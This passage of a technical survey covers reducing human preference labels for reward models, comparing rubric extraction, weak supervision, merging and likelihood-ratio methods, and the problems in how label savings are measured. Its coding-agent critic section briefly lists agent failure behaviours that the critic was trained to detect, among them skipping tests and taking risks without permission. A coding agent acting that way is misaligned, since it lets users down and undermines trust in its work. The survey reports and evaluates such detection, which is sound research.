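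Xie and colleagues also measured the contribution of individual steps, using Qwen3-32B. Criteria that the model wrote in one pass, without checking, raised RewardBench 2 accuracy from 75.6 to 79.8. The full loop raised it to 82.3, and revising the criteria without checking them against the label raised it to 82.0. RM-Bench tests whether a grader can look past length and formatting. Revising without checking gave no benefit on this benchmark, and only the checked criteria clearly raised the score, from 85.7 to 88.1.

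Each use of the method also takes more compute, because the grader processes a long list of criteria and works best with a majority of five votes.

Xie and colleagues then used the grader to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policy won 57.0% of comparisons after a correction for style, while a policy trained on Skywork's labels won 50.3%. Without the correction, the policy trained on Skywork's labels did slightly better, 55.1% to 54.2%. The criteria reward clarity and conciseness, so they may have made the policy less likely to win by writing longer answers.

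### The same loop for images

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the loop to image generation and editing. A model that can read images writes five sets of criteria for each of 100 pairs, checks them, and combines those that pass into one rubric. The rubric raised graders' accuracy by between 1.7 and 6.3 points across four tests.

The study also tried a version in which the prompt included human-curated example comparisons, each with a written reason for the choice. These are the results on HPDv3, a large set of human comparisons between images:

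| Grader | No rubric | Extracted rubric | Rubric with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 76.1% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The human examples helped far more than the extracted rubric, mostly by reducing position bias, the tendency to favour whichever image comes first. When the researchers swapped the two images, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 49.9%, a gap of 34.6 points. The extracted rubric narrowed the gap only to 31.6 points, while the human examples narrowed it to 10.3. The examples came from the benchmarks' own training data, so examples collected elsewhere should help less. Even so, writing reasons looks like a good use of an annotator's time, though a count of comparisons alone would not include that work.

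Two further experiments changed the rubric without adding any labels. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 20 candidates per pair instead of five, its accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 70.2% to 74.4%. With Gemini as the grader, accuracy was 75.9% with no rubric, 77.5% with rubrics written by Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with rubrics written by Gemini. Generating more candidates and using a better model to write the rubrics both helped, so the number of comparisons was not the only limit on accuracy, and perhaps not the main one.

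### Criteria that mislead the grader

A criterion can recover the label of one pair and still be wrong. If a criterion led the grader to pick an answer at random on each try, the grader would still pick the right one at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. In the image study, 87% of the criteria passed the check on the first attempt, and the researchers discarded fewer than 4% in the end.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, studied how much harm bad criteria do. They first trained reasoning reward models, which write out an analysis before naming the better answer, on 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Then they gave these models rubrics that the same base models had written without seeing the labels. They tested two base models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, on four benchmarks:

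| Average accuracy | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Reasoning reward model | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| The same, with self-written rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| The same, with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

Self-written rubrics lowered Tulu's accuracy by 2.2 points and raised Qwen's by 0.9. Most of them barely changed the model's confidence in either answer, but some helped or hurt a lot. On 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate rubrics from 1 to 5. Tulu scored 50.3% without a rubric, 58.5% with highly rated ones and 39.6% with poorly rated ones. For Qwen, the figures were 61.0%, 74.7% and 49.3%. The link between rating and accuracy is partly circular, because GPT-5 considered whether a rubric separated the correct answer from the wrong one when rating it.

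Their remedy, C2, teaches the model from both helpful and misleading rubrics. For each comparison the base model writes 16 rubrics, and each one gets a margin:

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

A rubric counts as helpful if it leads the model to the correct answer with a larger margin than the model had without it. It counts as misleading if it leads the model to the wrong answer with a lower margin than before. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on its own, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 gives a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 gives a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, since the model still chooses correctly but with a smaller margin.

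The most helpful rubric and the most misleading one are then used to train two models. The rubric writer learns to prefer the helpful rubric, and the grader learns to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the grader classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without one.

Out of 5,000 comparisons, 4,903 produced both kinds of rubric with Tulu and 4,648 with Qwen. In more than nine comparisons in ten, the model could write one rubric that led it to the right answer and another that led it to the wrong one. This is a strong reason to test extracted criteria on pairs that weren't used to write them. Xie and colleagues define three measures for this, which are coverage (how often a criterion gives a verdict), precision (how often that verdict is right), and how far accuracy falls when the criterion is removed. If the hinge criterion gave a verdict on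 40 of 100 new pairs and was right on 34, it would have 40% coverage and 85% precision.

C2 beat the reasoning reward model by 3.3 points with Tulu and 3.8 with Qwen. This test is fairer than most in this area because both methods used the same 5,000 comparisons. However, C2 drew about three times as many training examples from them and used about 2.5 times as much text for each judgement. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave the reasoning reward model extra votes to match C2's computing, C2 still led by two to three points on RewardBench.

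The misleading rubrics were the most important part of C2's training. Without them, its average over three benchmarks fell from 64.5 to 60.9 with Tulu, slightly below the ordinary reasoning model's 61.4. With Qwen, it fell from 83.5 to 80.7, compared with 79.6 for the ordinary model. The training also made C2 less sensitive to poor rubrics. When the share of poor rubrics on the 300 hard pairs rose from one in ten to nine in ten, C2 dropped from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary Qwen model dropped from 73% to 52%.

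Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised Tulu's accuracy by 15.4 points, nearly five times as much as C2 did. A team with a weak grader should probably get criteria from a stronger model before trying to extract them from its own comparisons.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes Rubric-ARM, which also trains both a rubric writer and a grader on comparisons and rewards them when the grader picks the preferred answer. Rubric-ARM's writer receives only the prompt, while C2's writer also receives the two answers. Rubric-ARM's writer therefore can't tailor a rubric to one pair, and a developer can reuse the rubric for every answer to that prompt.

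### A rubric writer trained on 1,000 pairs

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model to teach a small one to write criteria. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, examines each answer in a pair and must quote the passage that supports each judgement. It then turns the differences between the answers into a short rubric. The researchers keep the rubric only if a language model that applies it picks the preferred answer. They train Qwen3-8B on these rubrics to write its own for new pairs, and another copy of Qwen3-8B grades the answers.

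In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. On its own, the grader picks a long, heavily formatted answer that breaks off mid-sentence. When the trained writer adds the rule that the answer must be complete, the grader picks the short answer instead.

Over three benchmarks, the grader averaged 76.4 without rubrics, 79.0 with rubrics the teacher wrote in one step, and 85.8 with the full method, which used 3,000 pairs. Training the writer on 1,000 pairs gave 85.6, and 12,000 pairs gave 86.0. When Liu, Yan and colleagues also trained the grader, it improved until about 3,000 examples and then stayed level up to 20,000.

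The gain of more than nine points looks less impressive next to other studies of the same grader. Three papers report RewardBench and RM-Bench scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Source | RewardBench, no rubric | RewardBench, full method | RM-Bench, no rubric | RM-Bench, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yan and colleagues | 79.7 | 90.4 | 74.7 | 86.1 |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | 89.1 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 87.8 |
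| Xie and colleagues | 92.9 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 88.3 |

Without rubrics, Xie and colleagues' grader scored higher on both benchmarks than Liu, Yan and colleagues' grader did with them. Differences in prompts, voting and how long the model reasons before answering could all contribute. Results with rubrics are much closer together than results without them, so the size of a gain depends mostly on how well the rubric-free grader was set up. It makes sense to tune that grader before measuring how much rubrics improve it.

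### Why a plateau is not a saving

The flat curve between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs shows that the rubric writer gained little from more pairs of this kind. Liu, Yan and colleagues compare their method with reward models that other groups trained on other data. To measure how many labels the method saves, they would need a second curve for an ordinary reward model trained on growing portions of the same data.

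The published curve is compatible with three cases. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-8B might need 40,000 comparisons to reach 85.6, 40 times as many as the rubric method's 1,000, or it might need only 2,000, twice as many. It might also keep improving to 90 while the rubric method stayed at 86, in which case the rubric method's plateau would be an approximation floor.

The curve also has no points between no rubrics and 1,000 pairs, so it doesn't show how many pairs were needed for most of the improvement. Average accuracy rose by 9.2 points over those first 1,000 pairs and by 0.4 points over the next 11,000. If 50 pairs would have done almost as well as 1,000, the method needs fewer labels than its authors claim.

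Another difficulty is that each pair includes the teacher's rubric as well as the label. The rubric is several sentences about what matters in that answer. From 1,000 pairs, the small model mostly learns how the teacher writes criteria, and it's not surprising that it learns this quickly. The domain knowledge comes largely from the teacher's pretraining.

Finally, many of the labels are not human. The pairs come from OpenRubrics, which draws on both UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and the human-labelled HelpSteer3. Even a proven reduction in the number of pairs would therefore only partly reduce human work.

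### Other uses of extracted criteria

Extracted criteria can also supplement a learned reward instead of replacing it. AutoRule, by Wang and Xiong (2025), extracts rules from a language model's written reasoning about preferences and adds them to a learned reward, much as Mu and colleagues did with human-written rules. Xie and colleagues class AutoRule among the methods that generate criteria without verifying them. A bad rule probably does less harm when a learned reward also contributes to the score. But the learned reward still needs its own comparisons, as it does in Mu and colleagues' system.

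A developer can look for features before collecting any preferences. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds features that describe the texts themselves, so comparisons are needed only to set the weights, as with the 14 hand-written features in Go and colleagues' work. But the features that best describe a collection of reviews, such as the type of product, may have nothing to do with which summary people prefer.

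A fixed list of criteria can also go out of date as the policy learns to produce different outputs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during reinforcement learning by comparing pairs of responses. Across several benchmarks, it reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. This suggests that experts' first lists leave out criteria that only become apparent during training.

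### Separating the comparisons from the pretraining

The studies with published accuracy figures differ in where their knowledge came from and in how fair their baselines are:

| Study | Main sources of knowledge | Who made the labels | Did an ordinary baseline use the same comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Pretraining, plus 70 comparisons | People in one version, GPT-4 in the other | No, the trained reward models used far more |
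| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Pretraining, plus 100 comparisons | Unclear | No |
| Liu, Yan and colleagues | A larger teacher model, plus 3,000 comparisons | A mixture of people and AI | No |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Pretraining, plus 5,000 comparisons | GPT-4 | Yes |

The one study with a matched baseline used no human labels and tested only one dataset size. It shows that rubrics can improve accuracy with the same comparisons, but not how many comparisons they replace.

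A team can run a small experiment to find out what its own labels contribute. It splits 200 comparisons in half and extracts criteria from one half. On the other half, it tests the grader with no criteria, with criteria that a model wrote from the prompts alone, and with the extracted criteria. If the last two do equally well, the criteria came from pretraining and the team could have skipped the labels. With 100 test pairs, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly ten percentage points or more, so a team that sees a smaller difference should label more test pairs before relying on it.

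## Adding training signals other than human comparisons

A team that can afford 1,000 human comparisons can usually generate 100,000 unlabelled pairs for very little money. With auxiliary signals, the team can train the reward model on those pairs or use what another model has already learned. The reward model still takes raw text as input, so it can learn about properties that nobody listed. But every auxiliary signal has systematic errors, which don't average out when more of the same signal is added.

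### Heuristics that vote

The easiest signal to produce comes from labelling functions. Each is a few lines of code that compare two outputs and either choose one or abstain, using a rule such as "prefer the longer summary". Any single function is unreliable, so a second program, the label model, weights and combines their choices to estimate the probability that each output is the better one. The reward model then trains on these estimated labels together with the human ones, an approach called weak supervision.

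If the functions make their mistakes independently, the right weight for a function that is correct with probability a is its log-odds, w = ln(a / (1 − a)). A coin flip gets a weight of zero. Suppose a shop has two summaries of headphone reviews and three functions, whose accuracy it knows from earlier comparisons:

| Labelling function | Accuracy | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the summary that names more aspects | 70% | 0.85 | A |
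| Prefer the longer summary | 60% | 0.41 | A |
| Prefer the summary with fewer numbers that appear in no review | 80% | 1.39 | B |

A majority vote would choose A, but the label model gives A a probability of sigmoid(0.85 + 0.41 − 1.39) = 0.47, which narrowly favours B. A team would normally discard a label this uncertain.

If neither summary contains a number, the third function abstains and the other two give A a probability of 0.78. That is probably too high, because longer summaries usually name more aspects, so the two votes are largely redundant. If length carries no information beyond the aspect count, the right figure is 0.70. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* that unknown dependence of this kind can make combined labels unreliable, and they attach a confidence interval to each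 label's probability. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) assumes independence and argues that minor violations do little harm in practice.

The same paper estimates that a team needs hundreds to thousands of labelled examples to measure how accurate its functions are. Weak functions need the most. For example, distinguishing a function that is 53% accurate from a coin flip takes about 1,100 labelled pairs on which the function votes.

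### What the votes added to human labels

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used up to nine labeling functions per dataset. The functions covered length, reading ease, vocabulary, sentiment, the count of numbers, phrases that GPT-4 had suggested, and lists of offensive words. Snorkel, a widely used label model, combined their votes.

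The researchers kept between 1% and 10% of the original comparisons, hid the labels on the rest, and relabelled those pairs with the heuristics. MT-Bench, a human-labelled set of about 3,300 comparisons, was too small for this, so they generated 24,000 new pairs for it. They then trained DeBERTa V3, a small language model, as the reward model. The scores below are F1, which should be close to preference accuracy for balanced pairs like these:

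| Dataset and labeller | Original comparisons | Without heuristic labels | Best run with them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, people | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 | +0.92 |
| | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 | +0.91 |
| | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 | −0.13 |
| | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 | −1.85 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's overall score | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 | +2.65 |
| | 2,419 | 61.43 | 63.42 | +1.99 |
| | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 | +0.43 |
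| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's averaged ratings | 1,146 | 65.11 | 68.28 | +3.17 |
| | 2,863 | 69.00 | 70.99 | +1.99 |
| | 5,726 | 71.60 | 73.51 | +1.91 |
| MT-Bench, people | 898 | 71.23 | 78.24 | +7.01 |

The gain shrinks as the original set of comparisons grows, and on HH-RLHF it turns into a loss. At face value, 968 UltraFeedback comparisons plus heuristic labels did as well as about 2,000 comparisons alone, a label saving of about 2x. With 2,419 comparisons, the saving falls to about 1.6x.

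Even these figures overstate the benefit of heuristic labels. Hauptvogel and colleagues chose each "best run" from up to 14 runs, using the same data on which they report its score. With 1,448 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the nine runs with heuristic labels average 53.18, almost the same as the 53.14 without them. The researchers also studied 10% of each dataset before writing the functions, so the runs reported as using 1% or 2% seem to have drawn on more labels than that.

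MT-Bench is the exception, since all 13 runs beat the baseline, by three points on average. The test set has only 386 pairs and every run shares one baseline, so the size of the gain is uncertain. MT-Bench was also easier for the heuristics. The length function was right 70% of the time there, against 52% on HH-RLHF.

The label model's accuracy above chance came mostly from length. The length function alone, with random guesses wherever it abstained, would have been right on about 52%, 57%, 67% and 69% of the training pairs in the four datasets, in the order of the table. The label model, which used all the functions, was right on 53%, 57%, 66% and 68%. None of the functions checks facts. For a request to find the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked "What year?" above "1867", the answer people preferred.

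The label model was also far too confident. It gave about half of the HH-RLHF pairs a confidence above 90%. If that had been justified, its overall accuracy would have been around 70% or more, not 53%. Log-odds weights based on the published accuracies could not have produced such high confidence, because even a unanimous vote of all nine functions would give only 85%. A hundred human labels on the label model's most confident pairs would reveal a gap this large. Without that check, adding all 130,248 heuristic labels to the 14,472 human ones lowered the score from 59.50 to 52.09.

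After finding bad labels, a team still has to work out which labeling function caused them. The label model makes this difficult, according to *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), which uses a small set of true labels to repair the functions.

In newer work, a language model writes the functions. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes PAJAMA, which combines generated programs that judge properties such as readability, relevance and structure. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), PAJAMA also sends uncertain pairs to a language model judge. The paper reports that, on RewardBench, reward models trained on PAJAMA's labels beat ones trained on a proprietary model's labels, at a fiftieth of the cost. Machines made both sets of labels, so the reported saving is in machine labelling rather than human comparisons.

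### Ranking the factors instead of weighting them

Experts often find it easier to rank factors by importance than to assign them numerical weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces HERON, a method that turns such a ranking into preference labels. A program compares two outputs on the most important factor and, if the gap exceeds a margin, labels the better one as preferred. Otherwise it moves to the next factor, and it discards the pair if no factor separates the two. The labels are then used to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

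Suppose a shop ranks freedom from invented claims first and aspect coverage second, with a margin of one point on each. Summary A scores 4.5 and 2.5, and summary B scores 4.0 and 4.0. The half-point gap on invented claims is too small to count, so B wins on coverage. (Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to the factor's standard deviation in the collected data.)

Their main test was traffic-light control, with six signals such as queue length and waiting time. The baseline was a weighted sum whose weights shrink by a constant factor from one signal to the next, with ten candidate values for that factor. HERON's policy scored higher than the baseline on an evaluation reward from earlier research, and also beat a policy trained directly on that reward. The second result suggests that part of the advantage came from HERON's reward being easier to learn from, not from better knowledge of what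 people want. When the researchers changed the cars' speed halfway through training, HERON also did better than the weighted sum, because its labels depend only on which output is ahead and not on the scale of a signal.

This method needs a ranking of the factors and a way to measure each one, but no human comparisons. For language models, Bukharin and colleagues used public datasets that already include ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A team without such ratings would need a grader or annotators to supply them.

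The tree also introduces errors that better measurement can't fix. Several moderate advantages lower in the tree can never outweigh a clear loss at the top, and the margins can produce circular preferences. Suppose three summaries score 5.0, 4.2 and 3.4 on invented claims and 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0 on coverage. The second beats the first on coverage, the third beats the second on coverage, and the first beats the third on invented claims. A reward model gives each summary one score, so it must get at least one of these pairs wrong.

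A shop can check the ranking by having experts label a hundred pairs and grouping the results by the level of the tree that decided each pair. If the experts often disagree with the first level's decisions, the top factor doesn't dominate as the ranking assumes, and a weighted sum would probably fit better.

### Learning from work with no recorded outcome

A team can train a reward model to predict other things instead of producing more preference labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. Their reward model, called a critic, scores the record of a coding agent's work. A coding agent is a language model that edits and runs software at a user's request.

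The researchers split 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says the job is finished. The best evidence of success was code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final version of the code. This measure was available for only 5,349 segments, about 4%, because the researchers couldn't trace most segments to a saved change. Users also rarely give ratings.

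For every segment, OpenAI's o3 model then labelled up to 24 behaviours, such as skipping tests, misreading the request, or prompting a complaint from the user. It never saw the outcomes. The critic, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, learned to predict both kinds of label at once:

loss = outcome loss (where an outcome exists) + behaviour loss (on every segment).

Segments without an outcome are useful because the two predictions share almost all of the critic's parameters. With outcomes alone, the critic would have 4,266 training examples, averaging 38,000 tokens each, and could learn to predict success from a quirk of one agent's writing. The behaviour labels on 150,290 segments train the shared layers to detect skipped tests and unfinished code. The critic then needs the outcomes only to learn how those properties relate to success.

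The critic needs o3 only during training, while a feature model needs a grader for every new output. The critic can still use anything in the text, and it takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

Wang and colleagues tested how well critics predict real outcomes, measured by AUC, and how well they choose among eight attempts at a task from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems. The last column covers the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed:

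| Training | Real outcomes, AUC | Correct choice from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark data only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Survival only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and behaviours, success = all code survives | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival and behaviours, success = at least half survives | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival and behaviours, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
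| Merge only | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |

("Merge" means that the project accepted the proposed change. The AUC for the benchmark-only critic is for survival.)

Behaviour labels improved the choice among attempts in three of four versions. The headline gain of 10.2 points amounts to about 15 tasks, or 3 points over all 500 tasks. On real outcomes, the labels raised the AUC in only one version and lowered it in the other three, so the result depends heavily on how a team defines success. In a third test, the critic accepts the first attempt that scores above a fixed threshold. The survival-only critic gained slightly more over random choice there (19.1 points against 17.7) but needed more attempts.

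The effects of individual behaviours may explain why the benchmark benefited more. Skipping tests lowered the success rate by 21 and 14 points on the two benchmarks, but lowered code survival in real use by only one point, which is within the noise. Some effects reversed in real use, where code survived slightly more often after an agent repeated a failed action or took risks without permission. The clearest warning sign was a user asking to undo the work, which was associated with a 13-point drop in code survival.

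The strongest evidence for the behaviour labels is that they helped the critic transfer between agents. When choosing among four attempts, the survival-only critic beat random choice by 7.0 points when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random with Claude Opus 4.5. With behaviour labels, the critic beat random choice by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 points with Opus.

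Recorded outcomes were still better than predicted ones for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on three equally large sets of segments. The model solved 231 of the 500 tasks after training on random segments, 239 after training on segments the critic rated highly, and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived.

People never checked o3's labels. The critic reproduces them fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.78, but that measures agreement with o3, not whether the labels are correct. To check them, engineers could label a hundred segments for the three or four behaviours that seem to matter most, taking half from the segments o3 flagged because a random sample would contain too few examples of the rarer behaviours.

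The experiments involve no human comparisons, so they don't measure any saving in human labels. A shop could adapt the idea by training a raw-text reward model to predict Nath and colleagues' feature scores for every summary while also fitting their 940 comparisons, but neither paper tests that combination.

### Averaging in a specialist's weights

Sometimes another team has already trained a model on the domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, start with a general reward model and a language model that has learned to solve maths problems, both fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. For each parameter θ in the main layers they take a weighted average:

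θ(merged) = λ · θ(specialist) + (1 − λ) · θ(reward model).

The final layer, which produces the score, comes unchanged from the reward model. With λ = 0.35, the merged model keeps 35% of what maths training changed and 65% of what reward training changed. Merging needs no further training and no maths comparisons.

The researchers merged a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model with two maths models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and with a coding model. The first four columns are preference accuracy on parts of RewardBench. For the last, another Llama 2 model wrote 16 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the reward model chose one:

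| Reward model | Maths | Code | Hard chat | Safety | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| With MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| With MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| With the coding model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on a small maths set | 68.7 | 79.1 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 35.2 |

Merging gave large gains in the target area and small losses elsewhere. Lin and colleagues say that each specialist helps most in its own domain, but MetaMath, a math model, improved the code score more than the coding model did. The merge may be adding general step-by-step reasoning as much as knowledge of one subject. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, merging in the coding model made no difference when the reward model chose among 16 answers.

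The GSM8K result is a better guide to how much merging helps than the RewardBench maths score. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct answer is a reference solution and the wrong one comes from GPT-4, so a reward model can raise its score by recognising style. Merging raised the maths score of a reward model built on Mistral-7B from 55.0 to 85.0, but improved its choice among GSM8K answers by only 2.4 points.

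Lin and colleagues advise choosing λ on a small labelled set from the domain, and expect a good value between 0.2 and 0.5. They base that range on RewardBench, which also supplies most of their results. Performance drops at high λ because too little of the reward training survives. To see whether the small set would be better spent on training, they fine-tuned on it instead, which barely changed the other scores. Judging by the reported percentages, however, the maths set seems to have only 32 pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many maths comparisons the merge replaces, which might be several hundred or many thousands. (GPT-4 also made the preferences behind the original Llama 2 reward model, so the base wasn't free of machine labels.)

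A team can use merging only if a suitable specialist model exists with the same architecture and starting point as the reward model. Lin and colleagues tested maths and code, and left medicine, law and finance for future work.

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) extends the idea to images by merging text preferences into a model that reads pictures. It compares plain averaging with more elaborate ways of combining weights, and tunes the settings on 400 examples. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that averaging several specialist reward models did not produce one that worked well in every domain. Lin and colleagues successfully merged a maths and a coding model into one reward model, but those two domains are closely related.

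The main risk is that the merged model gets worse outside the domain, which a validation set of maths problems can't reveal. A team can check for this without much labelling by running the original and merged models on a few thousand unlabelled pairs from every kind of prompt it expects, then having people label only the pairs that the two models rank differently. If people agree with the original model's ranking on most of the safety pairs they label, the team should lower λ or keep the original model for safety prompts.

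### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

The usual way to get labels from a language model is to ask which output is better, sometimes with human labels to guide it, as Liu and colleagues did. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, never ask. They take two models from the same family, one better aligned with human preferences than the other, and calculate how likely each model is to write a given output y for a prompt x:

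r(x, y) = log [P(strong writes y | x) / P(weak writes y | x)].

Suppose reply A has a log-probability of −40 under the strong model and −46 under the weak one. Its reward is the difference, 6. Reply B has log-probabilities of −30 and −33, for a reward of 3. Both models assign B a higher probability, perhaps because it is shorter, but A is labeled as preferred because its reward is higher.

Domain knowledge enters through instructions that go before the prompt in both models. Xu and colleagues wrote guidelines and worked examples for safety, for code and maths, and for difficult chat. Another language model, the router, assigns each prompt to a domain. On RewardBench, with two versions of Mistral-7B, the scores were:

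| Instructions | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| "You are a helpful AI assistant." | 83.5 | 87.8 | 80.1 |
| Safety, for every prompt | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| Code and maths, for every prompt | 89.9 | 89.7 | 83.0 |
| Chosen by the router | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |

When Xu and colleagues asked the strong model to judge the pairs directly, it scored 50.0, no better than guessing. The best ordinary reward model built on Mistral-7B scored 80.4, so the ratio is a good way to get labels from a weak judge.

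The domain instructions produced only part of the headline gain of 5.4 points, because one generic sentence with no domain knowledge produced 2.9 points and nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. The router scored no higher overall than using the code and maths instructions for every prompt. Safety guidelines scored about eight points higher on safety than the generic sentence, but the researchers chose among versions of them on RewardBench itself. A prompt tuned automatically on a separate safety dataset scored 87.6, still about four points above the generic sentence. Adding a fifth guideline lowered the safety score from 91.6 to 87.8.

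Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 22.3% to 34.6% without instructions and to 37.4% with the router. Labels from ArmoRM, a strong conventional reward model, raised it to 30.6%. ArmoRM's labels did better on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-corrected win rate of 55.2% against 40.7%.

The method requires no new annotation, but much of the human work may have gone into training the strong model, which had already learned from preferences. When neither model had preference training, the overall RewardBench score was 67.0, and labels from that pair raised Llama's AlpacaEval score only from 22.9% to 23.3%. Xu and colleagues conclude from 221 pairs of models that a wider alignment gap gives a better signal. This does not always hold, because replacing the weak model in the table with an even weaker one lowered the score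 from 77.2 to 71.9.

The ratio rewards every difference between the two models, whether or not people care about it. If preference training also made the strong model wordier, longer outputs will tend to score higher. Using the safety instructions for every prompt raised the average length of Llama's AlpacaEval answers from 1,899 to 2,850. A team can detect this by having people label two small batches of output pairs per domain, one in which the ratio favours the longer output and one in which it favours the shorter. If people agree with the ratio much less often in the first batch, the ratio is partly measuring length.

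## Measuring how many labels were saved

A team that has built a reward model from features, rules or auxiliary signals doesn't know how many comparisons it would have needed without them. Nath and colleagues' factor of 21 and Liu, Yan and colleagues' flat curve don't show this number, because neither study trained an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons.

### The test a claimed saving should pass

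1. Set aside human-labelled comparisons for testing, from prompts that appear nowhere in the training data.
2. Shuffle the remaining comparisons and cut nested subsets, such as the first 100, 200, 400 and 800.
3. Train the method and a strong baseline on every subset. Start both from the same language model and tune both equally hard, without looking at the test comparisons.
4. Repeat everything with new shuffles and random seeds, and average the results.
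5. Draw both learning curves, choose an accuracy, and work out the label saving from the number of comparisons each model needs to reach it.

When both models train on the same subsets, a lucky draw of easy pairs helps both. Nesting the subsets ensures that each step along the curve only adds data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) nests its training sets, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts in a fixed order. Each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. A large reward model supplied the labels, so the study is a guide to building subsets but not to the value of human labels. A shop with several comparisons per product should also add whole products at a time. A model probably learns less from ten pairs of summaries about the same headphones than from ten pairs about ten products.

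The number of labels saved is the horizontal distance between the curves. The vertical distance can be misleading because a one-point lead may correspond to very few labels where the baseline is rising steeply and thousands where it has almost levelled off.

### A case with human labels

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) came close to this protocol. Its method gives the reward model a rough indication of how strongly people prefer the winner of each pair. Four people had labelled each pair in the dataset, MultiPref, and a pair on which all four agree probably has a clear winner. The method ranks the pairs within small groups by agreement and trains the model to give pairs with more agreement a larger gap between the two responses' scores.

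The baseline was a Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model learned from one person's choice per pair, on between 10% and 100% of about 5,800 usable training pairs. The researchers repeated this with 30 random splits and tested on the majority choice for up to 2,000 other pairs. (They split the data by pair, and many prompts have two pairs, so some test prompts also appear in training.) These are the preference accuracies on the human-labelled test pairs:

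| Share of training pairs | Ordinary model, three passes | Ordinary model, two passes | With agreement, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 71.6% | 73.6% | 75.0% |
| 40% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| 50% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 75.4% |

When trained on all the pairs, the ordinary model scored 74.2% after two passes over the data but 70.9% after three, because it had started to overfit. After three passes over only 10% of the data, it scored 71.0%, so the other 90% of the labels did not improve its three-pass score on this test. If the researchers had compared their own method on 10% of the data with only the three-pass model on all of it, they could have made a misleading claim of a more than tenfold saving in labels.

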